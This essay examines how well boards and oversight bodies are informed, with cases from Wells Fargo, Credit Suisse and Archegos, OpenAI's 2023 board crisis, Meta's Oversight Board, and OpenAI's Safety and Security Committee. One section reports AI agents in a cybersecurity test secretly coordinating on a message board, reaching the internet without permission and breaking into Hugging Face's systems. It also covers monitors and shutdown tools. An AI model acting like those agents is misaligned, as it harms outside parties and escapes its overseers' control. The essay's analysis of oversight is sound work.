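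The bank's investigators and personnel staff had enough information to work out the true total. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the independent directors commissioned from a law firm, puts much of the blame on Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network. According to passages quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*, she "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information", kept the dismissal figures from the board and resisted attempts to escalate the problem. The directors also faulted John Stumpf, the chairman and chief executive, for being "too slow to investigate or critically challenge" what the branches were doing, as quoted in 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017).

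The lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, but they worked for directors with a stake in the findings. The California Assembly Banking and Finance Committee pointed out that the four directors in charge of the inquiry included the board's chair, its vice-chair and the head of its risk committee. Bloxham (2017) complained in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the report largely ignored the board's own part in the scandal. The *Los Angeles Times* had described the pressure on branch staff in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank over it in May 2015. The directors therefore knew there was a problem and could have insisted on a full count of dismissals.

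A guilty plea provides better evidence than the directors' word that someone misled them. In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The charge concerned the same May 2015 memo to the risk committee, which she knew would also go to a regulator. The memo left out how many employees the bank had dismissed, or had allowed to resign, over sales misconduct.

The board acted quickly once the true figure was out. Stumpf left within about five weeks, and by April 2017 the bank had taken back or withheld more than $180 million in executives' pay, according to Wells Fargo's announcement. Public pressure may also have pushed the board to act, since the directors learned the figure when the public did and Congress was soon questioning Stumpf on television. They might have done much less if they had received the same figure privately in 2015.

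### Archegos, where the risk staff had the figures

Archegos Capital Management invested Bill Hwang's fortune in large bets on a few companies' shares, with banks providing most of the exposure. When some of those shares fell in March 2021, Archegos couldn't pay what it owed. Its banks lost about $10 billion, just over half of it at Credit Suisse.

Credit Suisse (2021) published the findings of an investigation that the law firm Paul Weiss carried out for a committee of four directors. The bank's systems had identified the risks, but the unit that dealt with its client Archegos "systematically ignored" them, in the report's words as quoted by Bloomberg, so a lack of information does not seem to explain the failure. By the summer of 2020, the bank's estimate of what it might lose if Archegos failed was more than ten times its own limit. A committee that reviewed risky clients discussed Archegos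 that September and did not discuss it again until March 2021.

Risk staff spent the final weeks trying to get Archegos to accept terms requiring more collateral whenever its bets became riskier. Archegos kept putting them off. During that time, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos.

A shortage of formal power is the weakest rival explanation, because the bank's contract let it demand more collateral at a few days' notice and it could have refused new trades at any time. The facts fit lack of independence best. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster* describes a business more afraid of losing the client than of the risks the client posed. The head of the unit's risk team had previously worked in sales, where Archegos was one of his clients. The bank earned only about $17.5 million from Archegos in 2020, so habit and deference may have mattered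 more than greed.

The risk department's capacity also mattered, because it had lost experienced people and some of those who remained seem not to have understood how bad the position was. The business also had two heads, each of whom believed the other was in charge of the part that dealt with Archegos. This problem doesn't fit neatly under any of the rival explanations, since even if both heads had received every report on time, each could still have left Archegos to the other.

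Archegos is an imperfect counterexample, however, because the figures didn't reach the top of the bank. Hetzner (2021) reports that senior management didn't know about the exposure until the collapse. The directors would therefore have been in much the same position as those at Wells Fargo. A rule sending any exposure of ten times its limit or more straight to the board's risk committee would have shown the figures to people with less reason to please Hwang.

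Such a rule may already have existed. American regulations require the governing body of a swap dealer, which can be its board or its chief executive, to review a risk report every quarter, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*. The Paul Weiss report doesn't discuss whether anyone at Credit Suisse did so. If someone did, a senior overseer received the information and it made no difference.

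### Why failures make a poor sample

These four cases are known in detail only because they ended badly. *Boeing* (2021), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, places the Boeing suit in a series of cases that each followed a "corporate trauma".

Studying only companies that failed can make missing information look like a cause of failure when it isn't. Suppose 100 companies each have a serious hidden danger, and 80 of their boards don't know about it. Suppose also that information makes no difference, so half the companies suffer a disaster whether or not the board knows. Investigators will then study 50 disasters and find an uninformed board in 40 of them. Missing information will seem to explain 80% of the failures, although by assumption it explains none. To learn whether it matters, investigators would also need to know how many boards were uninformed at companies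 where nothing went wrong.

Several banks had Archegos as a client at the same time, which allows a rough comparison between them. None of them could see the full extent of what Archegos owed elsewhere. BDO's *Credit Suisse and the Archegos collapse* notes that some of the banks other than Credit Suisse reacted in time, and that the head of Goldman Sachs credited his bank's "prompt action". Speed and willingness to act seem to have separated Goldman from Credit Suisse in the last days, which counts against the view that information matters most. But Goldman's chief executive was not a neutral judge, and the banks also differed in many other ways, including how much collateral they held.

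Directors also have a reason to say that nobody told them about a problem, as OpenAI's former directors did after the events of 2023. Under the Caremark rule, a director is safest if the board had a reporting system and was deceived by the people who supplied its information. A director who admits to having seen a warning faces a much greater risk of liability. The Wells Fargo directors gave the safer account, so Tolstedt's guilty plea is more useful evidence than their report.

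At Blue Bell, the incentives were reversed. The shareholder needed to show that the board had heard nothing, while the directors pointed to the regular reports they had received. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, but they were arguing over laboratory results and minutes that the company had produced before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit. Records of that kind are the hardest evidence in these cases to explain away.

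## OpenAI's first board and Meta's Oversight Board

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back. Few overseers have a stronger formal power than dismissing the person they oversee, but the board could not make its decision last. The directors also complained that Altman had kept them from doing their job by not being open with them, so the case bears on information as well as formal power.

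The board had six members at the time. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The three outside members were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora.

The best evidence of what the former directors knew comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The witnesses were under oath, so their testimony deserves more weight than the interviews some had given earlier. But Musk's lawyers chose questions meant to show that Altman was dishonest, and the former directors had their own decision to defend.

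### How the directors found things out

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported Toner's testimony that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things." Shivon Zilis, also a director then, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about it. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has children with him, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

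In a deposition excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner said that other guests at a dinner had asked D'Angelo how the OpenAI Startup Fund worked and whether it created conflicts of interest. D'Angelo emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund, which invests in young AI companies. This worried them because Altman was supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI.

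The directors also learned by chance about a test of GPT-4 in India. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had given some users of its Bing search engine an early version of the model in 2022. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release, but it had not yet reviewed this one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an account from *The New Yorker* in which an employee stopped McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

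The directors could already ask for almost any record but, as in Adams and Ferreira's model, they lacked someone to tell them that there was something to ask about.

Management did show the board GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, months before the public saw it. Toner thought the demonstration made D'Angelo take his role more seriously, because the technology seemed to be advancing. In April 2023, Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest, since Quora sold access to several companies' models. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training competing models would be too great a conflict. Toner suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. If she was right, seeing GPT-4 made D'Angelo a better overseer but also put his seat at risk.

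### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board to the British government in October 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review. Their staff prepared detailed records for each review, including the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the process, but did not indicate that a version had reached users in India before the review.

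Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, told the court about the India test, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought the companies should learn to follow their own procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises the *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the magazine published its findings. On this account, the Deployment Safety Board had a formal role in approving models but no means of stopping a partner that didn't wait for approval. OpenAI's directors might not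 have been able to stop the test either, but if they had heard of it promptly, they could have asked Altman what he was doing to prevent another.

The directors also had trouble finding out what the Deployment Safety Board had decided. McCauley agreed under questioning that the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman included his claim that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about Altman, that Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. A director's right to ask for records worked here because Altman had made a specific claim that Toner could check. If the safety board had been required to send every decision to the directors, they would have learned the same thing without anyone having to doubt the chief executive's word.

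GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, apparently did go through the review. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

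Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave the jury a different version, in which Altman released the model without any review. Molo put this version to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, who said that no board should accept such conduct. Piedmont Exedra notes that Schizer's opinion was based on facts Molo had asked him to assume. His answer is therefore not evidence that the review didn't happen, and Murati was in a much better position to know whether it did.

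Murati caught the discrepancy because she worked with both men and could ask them. The directors relied on screenshots that reached them later. McCauley told the court that the board was supposed to oversee the company mainly through information from management, which it could no longer trust enough to make informed decisions.

### Altman's answers and the law firm's review

Altman rejected the general charge, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also said that he had never received any money from the Startup Fund. He said he had held its controlling position temporarily because he was the only executive without shares in OpenAI, and anyone else would have faced a worse tax bill (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam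 Altman’s battle*). This explains why he owned the fund, but not why D'Angelo had to find out about it by email.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, disputed the former directors' account in *The Economist* in 2024. They pointed out that ChatGPT used a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a reasonable defence on safety, since the launch added little new ability. It also helps explain why management might not have thought to raise the launch with the board. Altman told the court that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the directors. Neither of these reports from the trial includes a specific answer from him about India or GPT-4 Turbo.

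The other main source on OpenAI's first board is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its authority and had described its reasons accurately in its public statement. But it also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns.

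WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. This can be reconciled with McCauley's testimony, even though the six incidents she confirmed included two disputes over what the Deployment Safety Board had approved or needed to review, the India test, and Altman's slowness to accept an AI safety expert as a director. A director can believe that a model is harmless and still refuse to work with an executive who misreports how the company checked it. Campbell took a similar view of the India test, and in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner had complained of "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes", not of a dangerous product.

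The review had its own problem with independence. OpenAI had Taylor and Summers oversee it (OpenAI, 2023), and they chose the law firm, WilmerHale. McCauley testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about him. OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm dealt with particular incidents.

The trial didn't settle any of this. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether Altman misled the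 directors, because the lawsuit was about promises to Musk and the use of charitable assets.

### Five days in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the directors knew a good deal. Reuters (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had collected evidence against him at the board's request. In the resulting 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and much of the material came from Murati. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, used trial exhibits to reconstruct much of what followed.

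| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever sign a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive |
| Friday 17 November | The board announces the dismissal and removes Brockman as a director |
| Sunday 19 November | The board says it stands by its decision and, that night, turns to an outsider, Emmett Shear, to replace Murati |
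| Monday 20 November | Microsoft offers to hire OpenAI's staff to work under Altman. Murati and Sutskever sign a staff letter threatening to leave, which soon has more than 750 names |
| Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman |

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The directors gave in because most employees of the company they oversaw were about to leave, although nobody had overruled the board or shown that it lacked the right to dismiss Altman.

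### Was it evidence or leverage that the board lacked?

One explanation is that the board had evidence but didn't show it to the people whose support it needed. In its announcement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Altman testified that the directors told him the same thing and refused to elaborate. Staff and investors therefore had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. Murati, who had supplied some of the board's evidence, later complained that its process was neither trustworthy nor transparent.

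The directors may have felt unable to say more because, according to Hagey, they thought they couldn't reveal that Murati was a source. They had expected her to calm the staff, but Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had helped bring about the dismissal. A promise of confidentiality can help an overseer learn things and then stop it from using them. Any channel for staff concerns has this weakness, and a right to information doesn't remove it. The overseer also needs evidence it can cite in public, such as a dated record of a missed safety review.

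The other explanation is that Altman's supporters had leverage that no document could have offset. OpenAI depended on its researchers, and Microsoft's offer let them leave together and continue the same work. Employees also had a lot of money at stake. When the board acted, the company was arranging for them to sell some of their shares. During the talks about moving everyone to Microsoft, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. OpenAI had about 770 staff, so the lower figure averages roughly $32 million each, if it covered only people who still worked there.

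Microsoft also had leverage. Zilis recalled its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them." Looking for a solution, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the companies did not merge.

Two people who had already seen the board's evidence turned against it, which counts against the explanation that the board lost because staff didn't know what it knew. Sutskever had written the memo and voted for the dismissal, but he changed sides within three days. Asked why, he said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." Murati had provided screenshots for the memo, and her name was the first on the staff letter. By their own accounts, both switched because they expected the company to collapse.

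Toner and McCauley had seen the same evidence and did not join the revolt. They had no shares in OpenAI and did not work there, whereas Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion. This fits the view that independence matters most, since the people with the most to lose were the ones who gave way. Money can't fully explain why Sutskever joined the revolt, though, because he already owned those shares when he voted to dismiss Altman. The likely harm to the company had grown since that vote.

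Leverage therefore explains the board's defeat better than a lack of evidence does. Publishing the memo might have divided the staff, given the directors more time and made it harder for Murati to stay silent about her part, but it seems unlikely to have persuaded most employees to give up both Altman and their shares. The board's haste also hurt it. The directors gave Microsoft and other important parties no advance notice, and WilmerHale found that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems, not destabilise the company. Better preparation would have required time and experience more than a new right to information.

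Better information might still have helped the board earlier. An automatic report on the India test in 2022 would have given the directors a reason to demand better controls while the stakes were lower. Reports of every decision by the Deployment Safety Board would have made some misleading claims pointless and given the directors records to show others later. Instead, they learned of problems one at a time, often by accident, until they had lost confidence in Altman. By then, the only power they thought worth using was firing him. This is speculation, since a board that received such reports might have ignored them or lost a smaller fight in the same way.

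OpenAI's later changes address some of these problems. In March 2024 it announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, who could use it to give the kind of warning that McCauley got as she left a meeting. But the SSC chair's right to see the safety information the company's board receives would not have revealed the India test, because management hadn't told the board about it.

### Meta's Oversight Board and the cross-check programme

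Meta, then called Facebook, set up its Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The company must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's recommendations on wider policy. Meta funds the board through a separate trust. The board's charter entitles it to information reasonably required for a decision. In practice, Meta has the information and decides what to hand over, so the board often can't tell whether a refusal is reasonable.

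In January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol, then asked the Oversight Board to review the decision. The board ruled in May that Facebook was justified in suspending Trump but not in doing so indefinitely, because its rules didn't provide for indefinite suspensions. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook settled on a two-year suspension, so the board's formal power had an effect.

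The board published how many questions it had asked Facebook and how Facebook had responded. Its first transparency reports, in October 2021, gave totals for all the decisions it had published by the end of June, including the one on Trump.

| | Asked | Answered | Partly answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump decision | 46 | 37 | 2 | 7 |
| All decisions to the end of June 2021 | 156 | 130 | 12 | 14 |

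Facebook declined 15% of the questions in the Trump case, compared with about 6% in the others. The unanswered questions included how the design of Facebook's news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and whether the company had studied the role of its design choices in the events at the Capitol. Facebook said that some of the information wasn't reasonably required for the decision, and gave legal, privacy and technical reasons for withholding other material. These questions were among the most important about Facebook's own responsibility, so a high overall response rate could be misleading.

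The totals also didn't show the problem that turned out to be more serious. Under a programme called cross-check, Facebook gave posts by many prominent users extra review before removing them. It didn't mention the programme when it referred the Trump case to the board, although it had specifically asked for advice on how to treat political leaders. The board heard of cross-check only because it asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through the ordinary process.

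In its May ruling, the board recommended that Facebook explain cross-check and publish its error rates. Facebook replied that it couldn't feasibly track the error rates, and that the programme applied to "a small number of decisions." That September, the *Wall Street Journal* used leaked internal documents to show that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook then admitted to the board that its phrase could seem misleading, and explained that the number looked small beside the millions of decisions it made every day.

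Facebook then agreed to share documents about cross-check and asked the board for a full policy opinion, which the board published in December 2022. The board found that the programme served business interests more directly than the human rights aims Meta had claimed for it, and that harmful posts could stay up for days while they waited for extra review. Meta accepted most of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part, but refused to publicly label the politicians and other accounts that cross-check protected.

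The board had the same formal power over the programme in 2022 as in May 2021, which was only to make recommendations. By 2022 it knew much more about the programme, and Meta went much further in meeting its requests. This is better evidence for the importance of information than the events at OpenAI, but publicity could also explain the change. The leak embarrassed Meta as well as informing the board, and the company might have changed cross-check under public pressure even if the board had learned nothing new.

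Meta could also still make large decisions without much involvement from the Oversight Board. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and relax some of its rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had made the changes hastily and had not followed its usual procedure. The board's right to information helped it judge cases, but did not ensure that Meta would consult it before changing the rules.

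## OpenAI's safety committee in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, a stronger power than Meta's Oversight Board has over Meta's policies. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice. He said that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, and that waiting for the answer had delayed the release. He also testified that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, published these passages from the trial transcript.

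Kolter testified under oath, but he had an obvious interest in showing that his committee mattered. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what concerned it. Even so, his testimony is the best evidence from any AI company that an overseer can change the timing of a release by asking questions.

### Was it the data or the approval right?

The committee asked its questions before a final review, and the company needs the committee's approval to go ahead with the release. The release therefore has to wait until management answers, even if nobody orders a delay. This gives management a reason to send the data quickly. Most overseers don't have this advantage, because the decision goes ahead while they wait for answers.

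OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also ask for more tests, but management doesn't have to wait for its recommendation. If the group asked the same question as the Safety and Security Committee, the release could still happen on schedule. The committee's approval right therefore seems to have caused the delays, much as theory predicts when a release can't proceed without an overseer's approval.

By Kolter's account, the committee asked for information far more often than it asked for a delay, which suggests that it usually wanted to know more before deciding. A delay by itself only changes a model's release date, so the effect on safety depends on what the extra data led to. The requests made a good deal of difference if the data led OpenAI to add a safeguard or rerun a faulty test, but little if the committee read the data and then approved every model unchanged. Kolter's quoted testimony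 doesn't show which of these happened.

The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may never have asked for anything very burdensome. A request about a model that OpenAI had no plans to release would better test what the committee can do with information alone, since there would be no final review for the request to delay.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face intrusion

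In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never meant to release. The second, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also available to customers and played a smaller part.

Most of what is known about the warnings comes from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report, both published by OpenAI on 26 August 2026. The company investigated itself with help from outside lawyers and security experts, so its choice of facts deserves some caution, but the accounts include several unflattering admissions.

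Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving notes for one another on an internal server. OpenAI calls this a message board. The table shows when people at the company noticed it or something related, and how they responded.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission | Nobody grasps the wider significance |
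| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test and find that the agents are using a message board | On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that someone or something has gained administrator-level control of it | They open a security incident and start repairs. The leaders in charge don't know about the message board |
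| 6 July | No new warning | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the server's software, about a security flaw |
| 7 July | No new warning | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while the agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether its own data is safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads investigators to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had taken | OpenAI compares notes with Hugging Face, realises that its own agents were probably responsible, and stops the tests |

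OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the investigation that exposed the agents, but its staff did not connect the alert to the break-in until they spoke to Hugging Face the next day. For three days before that, OpenAI had treated the break-in as someone else's problem that might affect its data.

The most important fact, that the agents were communicating, had reached OpenAI's staff at least twice before 5 July, but not the leaders who took charge that day. They repaired a compromised server and let the tests restart. If they had known that agents from separate tests were sharing what they learned, they would have had a reason to keep the tests off until they understood why.

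This resembles Blue Bell, where managers did not pass on laboratory results. At OpenAI, however, the failure was lower down, where one group of staff did not get information from another, so the SSC could have known everything the leaders knew on 5 July and still missed the danger.

A lack of information does less to explain the response to the 27 June alert. The responders identified the test and saw what the agents were using the server for, yet they advised letting the test run. They may not have heard about the May observation, and the behaviour was new enough that its danger was easy to miss. They may also have grown used to similar incidents. Not For Private Gain repeats a quote in *Time* magazine from one employee, who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while." Better judgement about what counted as an emergency would have helped more here than another report.

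Anthropic and Meta models also got into other organisations' systems during tests, after being left in environments that were not properly closed off. The campaign Not For Private Gain believes that only OpenAI's staff found the problem early. On that view, OpenAI had more warning than the others, yet the campaign regards its incident as arguably the most serious.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much the warnings should have mattered. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," but in its shorter account it replaces "could" with "should." The shorter account is closer to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

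### What a right to be told might have changed

Pre-deployment evaluation access would not have covered the main model if that access applied only to releases. Even a right to the results of internal tests would have been hard to use, because the agents did the damage during a test, and the break-in might have been over before there was a final score to send to the committee.

An incident feed looks more promising, but a sensible committee might well have taken no further action after reading the report. If OpenAI had been required to tell the SSC about every security incident within two days of opening it, the committee would have heard about the server by 7 July, the day the tests resumed and four days before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the report would have come from leaders who didn't know about the message board, and it would have described a serious fault that engineers had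 found and repaired.

Only someone who compared the May observation, the June alert and the July incident could have seen the pattern. That person would have needed raw records from several teams, and the time and training to read them. Even an honest summary from management would have left out the connection, because management hadn't noticed it.

The committee would also have needed a way to keep the tests from restarting. Its contract with the company gives it the right to approve safety and security decisions, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions count. If restarting an internal test doesn't, Kolter's usual method of asking for more data would have failed, because the tests could have carried on while he waited.

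Some of the missing information didn't yet exist in a form that anyone could pass on, because OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flag suspicious passages. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company has refined its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, so the monitors should do well on it and may do less well on a different one.

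A day's warning would have been useful to a security team that could stop the test at once, but it would probably have been too short for a committee of part-time directors. The gap between late May and 11 July mattered more for the committee, since it gave the directors about six weeks to ask what was going on.

### What the SSC is known to have done

Only the outline of the committee's role after the intrusion is public. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee." A month later, OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the investigation and repairs had gone through its established safety governance processes, and described the committee's general role of independent oversight.

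OpenAI did not say what the committee had asked for or seen, or whether it had changed anything. It said the teams responding to the incident reported regularly to executive leadership throughout, but did not mention regular reports to the committee.

Nothing public shows whether the committee heard about any of the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the SSC informed as the incidents came to light, and what the committee had done in response. Kolter had not commented publicly by early September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

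The intrusion shows a failure of reporting among staff, but until OpenAI releases the committee's minutes or similar records, it is unclear whether reporting also failed between management and the committee. The committee may have received a report on the July server incident and seen no reason to object. That would weaken the claim that information matters most, because the committee would have had at least some of the facts and still let the tests resume.

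OpenAI also hasn't said whether the SSC approved the restart of training. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August, it wrote that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later. Restarting was a major decision about safety during development, which the SSC has a duty to oversee.

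### New rules for escalating a warning

OpenAI has since begun rewriting its incident procedures. In the technical report, it promises a protocol for misaligned behaviour, where a model pursues something its developers didn't intend. The protocol will define the severity of different kinds of behaviour, such as unauthorised communication between agents, and which ones staff must escalate. It will also set out which teams must take part in the response, and who can pause the activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

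These rules fit the failures of May to July quite closely. The team that noticed the message board would have had a procedure for whom to inform. Someone with a defined responsibility would have had to approve the 7 July restart of the tests, and could have asked what else was known about the server.

The rules don't specify when OpenAI must tell the SSC about an incident. OpenAI lists notifying affected outside parties, where appropriate, among the decisions that need a clear owner, but includes no similar step for its own oversight committee. In the same document, it describes the SSC as part of the governance process that reviewed the repairs, so the committee may be involved in practice. But nothing in the plan guarantees that the committee will learn of the next incident before OpenAI decides whether to carry on.

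OpenAI's planned shutdown tools may make the committee's need for records more pressing. The company is working on a way to terminate tests if alerted staff don't respond quickly, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. These tools would reduce the need for an overseer to intervene during an emergency, leaving people to decide whether to restart and what to change beforehand. Those decisions allow more time than stopping a running attack, so a part-time committee could reasonably take part in them if it had the records.

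The company's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, would be an obvious place for such a guarantee. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising it. The existing version dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain complains that this version doesn't reflect the split between the nonprofit and the company, or the SSC's power to require safeguards, even though OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year.

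The delay more immediately affected Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level of danger. OpenAI had intended to update the framework with suitable safeguards before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that the company classified Astra as Critical without having done so, and accused it of improvising the safeguards. OpenAI released the model in early September. The SSC has the final say on releases, so it would have had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough without a standard written in advance. With more test results, it could have learned what Astra could do, but not how much protection the company had previously considered sufficient.

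OpenAI's procedures have probably changed since August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, has a section on incident response and disclosure.

### Part-time directors and the staff they lack

Not For Private Gain argues that the SSC may not have enough people to read what it receives, because its members are part-time directors and there is no public sign that it has dedicated staff. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it announced in March were mostly for its charitable grants and general operations.

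Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit and the company, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company did that research and "ensures safety". A small charity could hardly duplicate the company's laboratories, but the restructuring agreements give a committee of the nonprofit the separate job of checking the company's safety work.

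Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. The SSC can ask management for reports from these teams, which are probably better placed than anyone outside the company to answer its questions, but they work for the managers whose decisions the committee is supposed to check. An analyst employed by the committee wouldn't have to worry about a career inside the company when asking a team why it hadn't mentioned something.

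The critics argue from an absence of public evidence, and the committee may have help that outsiders can't see. The agreement setting out the company's support for the nonprofit is private. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" on this point and asked it to publish figures for the SSC's funding, staff and access to technology.

A full-time analyst on such a staff, with access to the incident records, might have connected the Hugging Face warnings. A director who spends a few days a month on OpenAI probably would not have, even with access to every record.

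The committee gained expertise when Paul Christiano joined it on 9 September. While working at OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models with people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center to study whether a model might threaten the people who built it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

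A member with that background should be much better at working out which records to request, a difficulty Adams and Ferreira identified for part-time directors. One expert can't read everything either, but he might have recognised what could happen when agents pass notes to one another.

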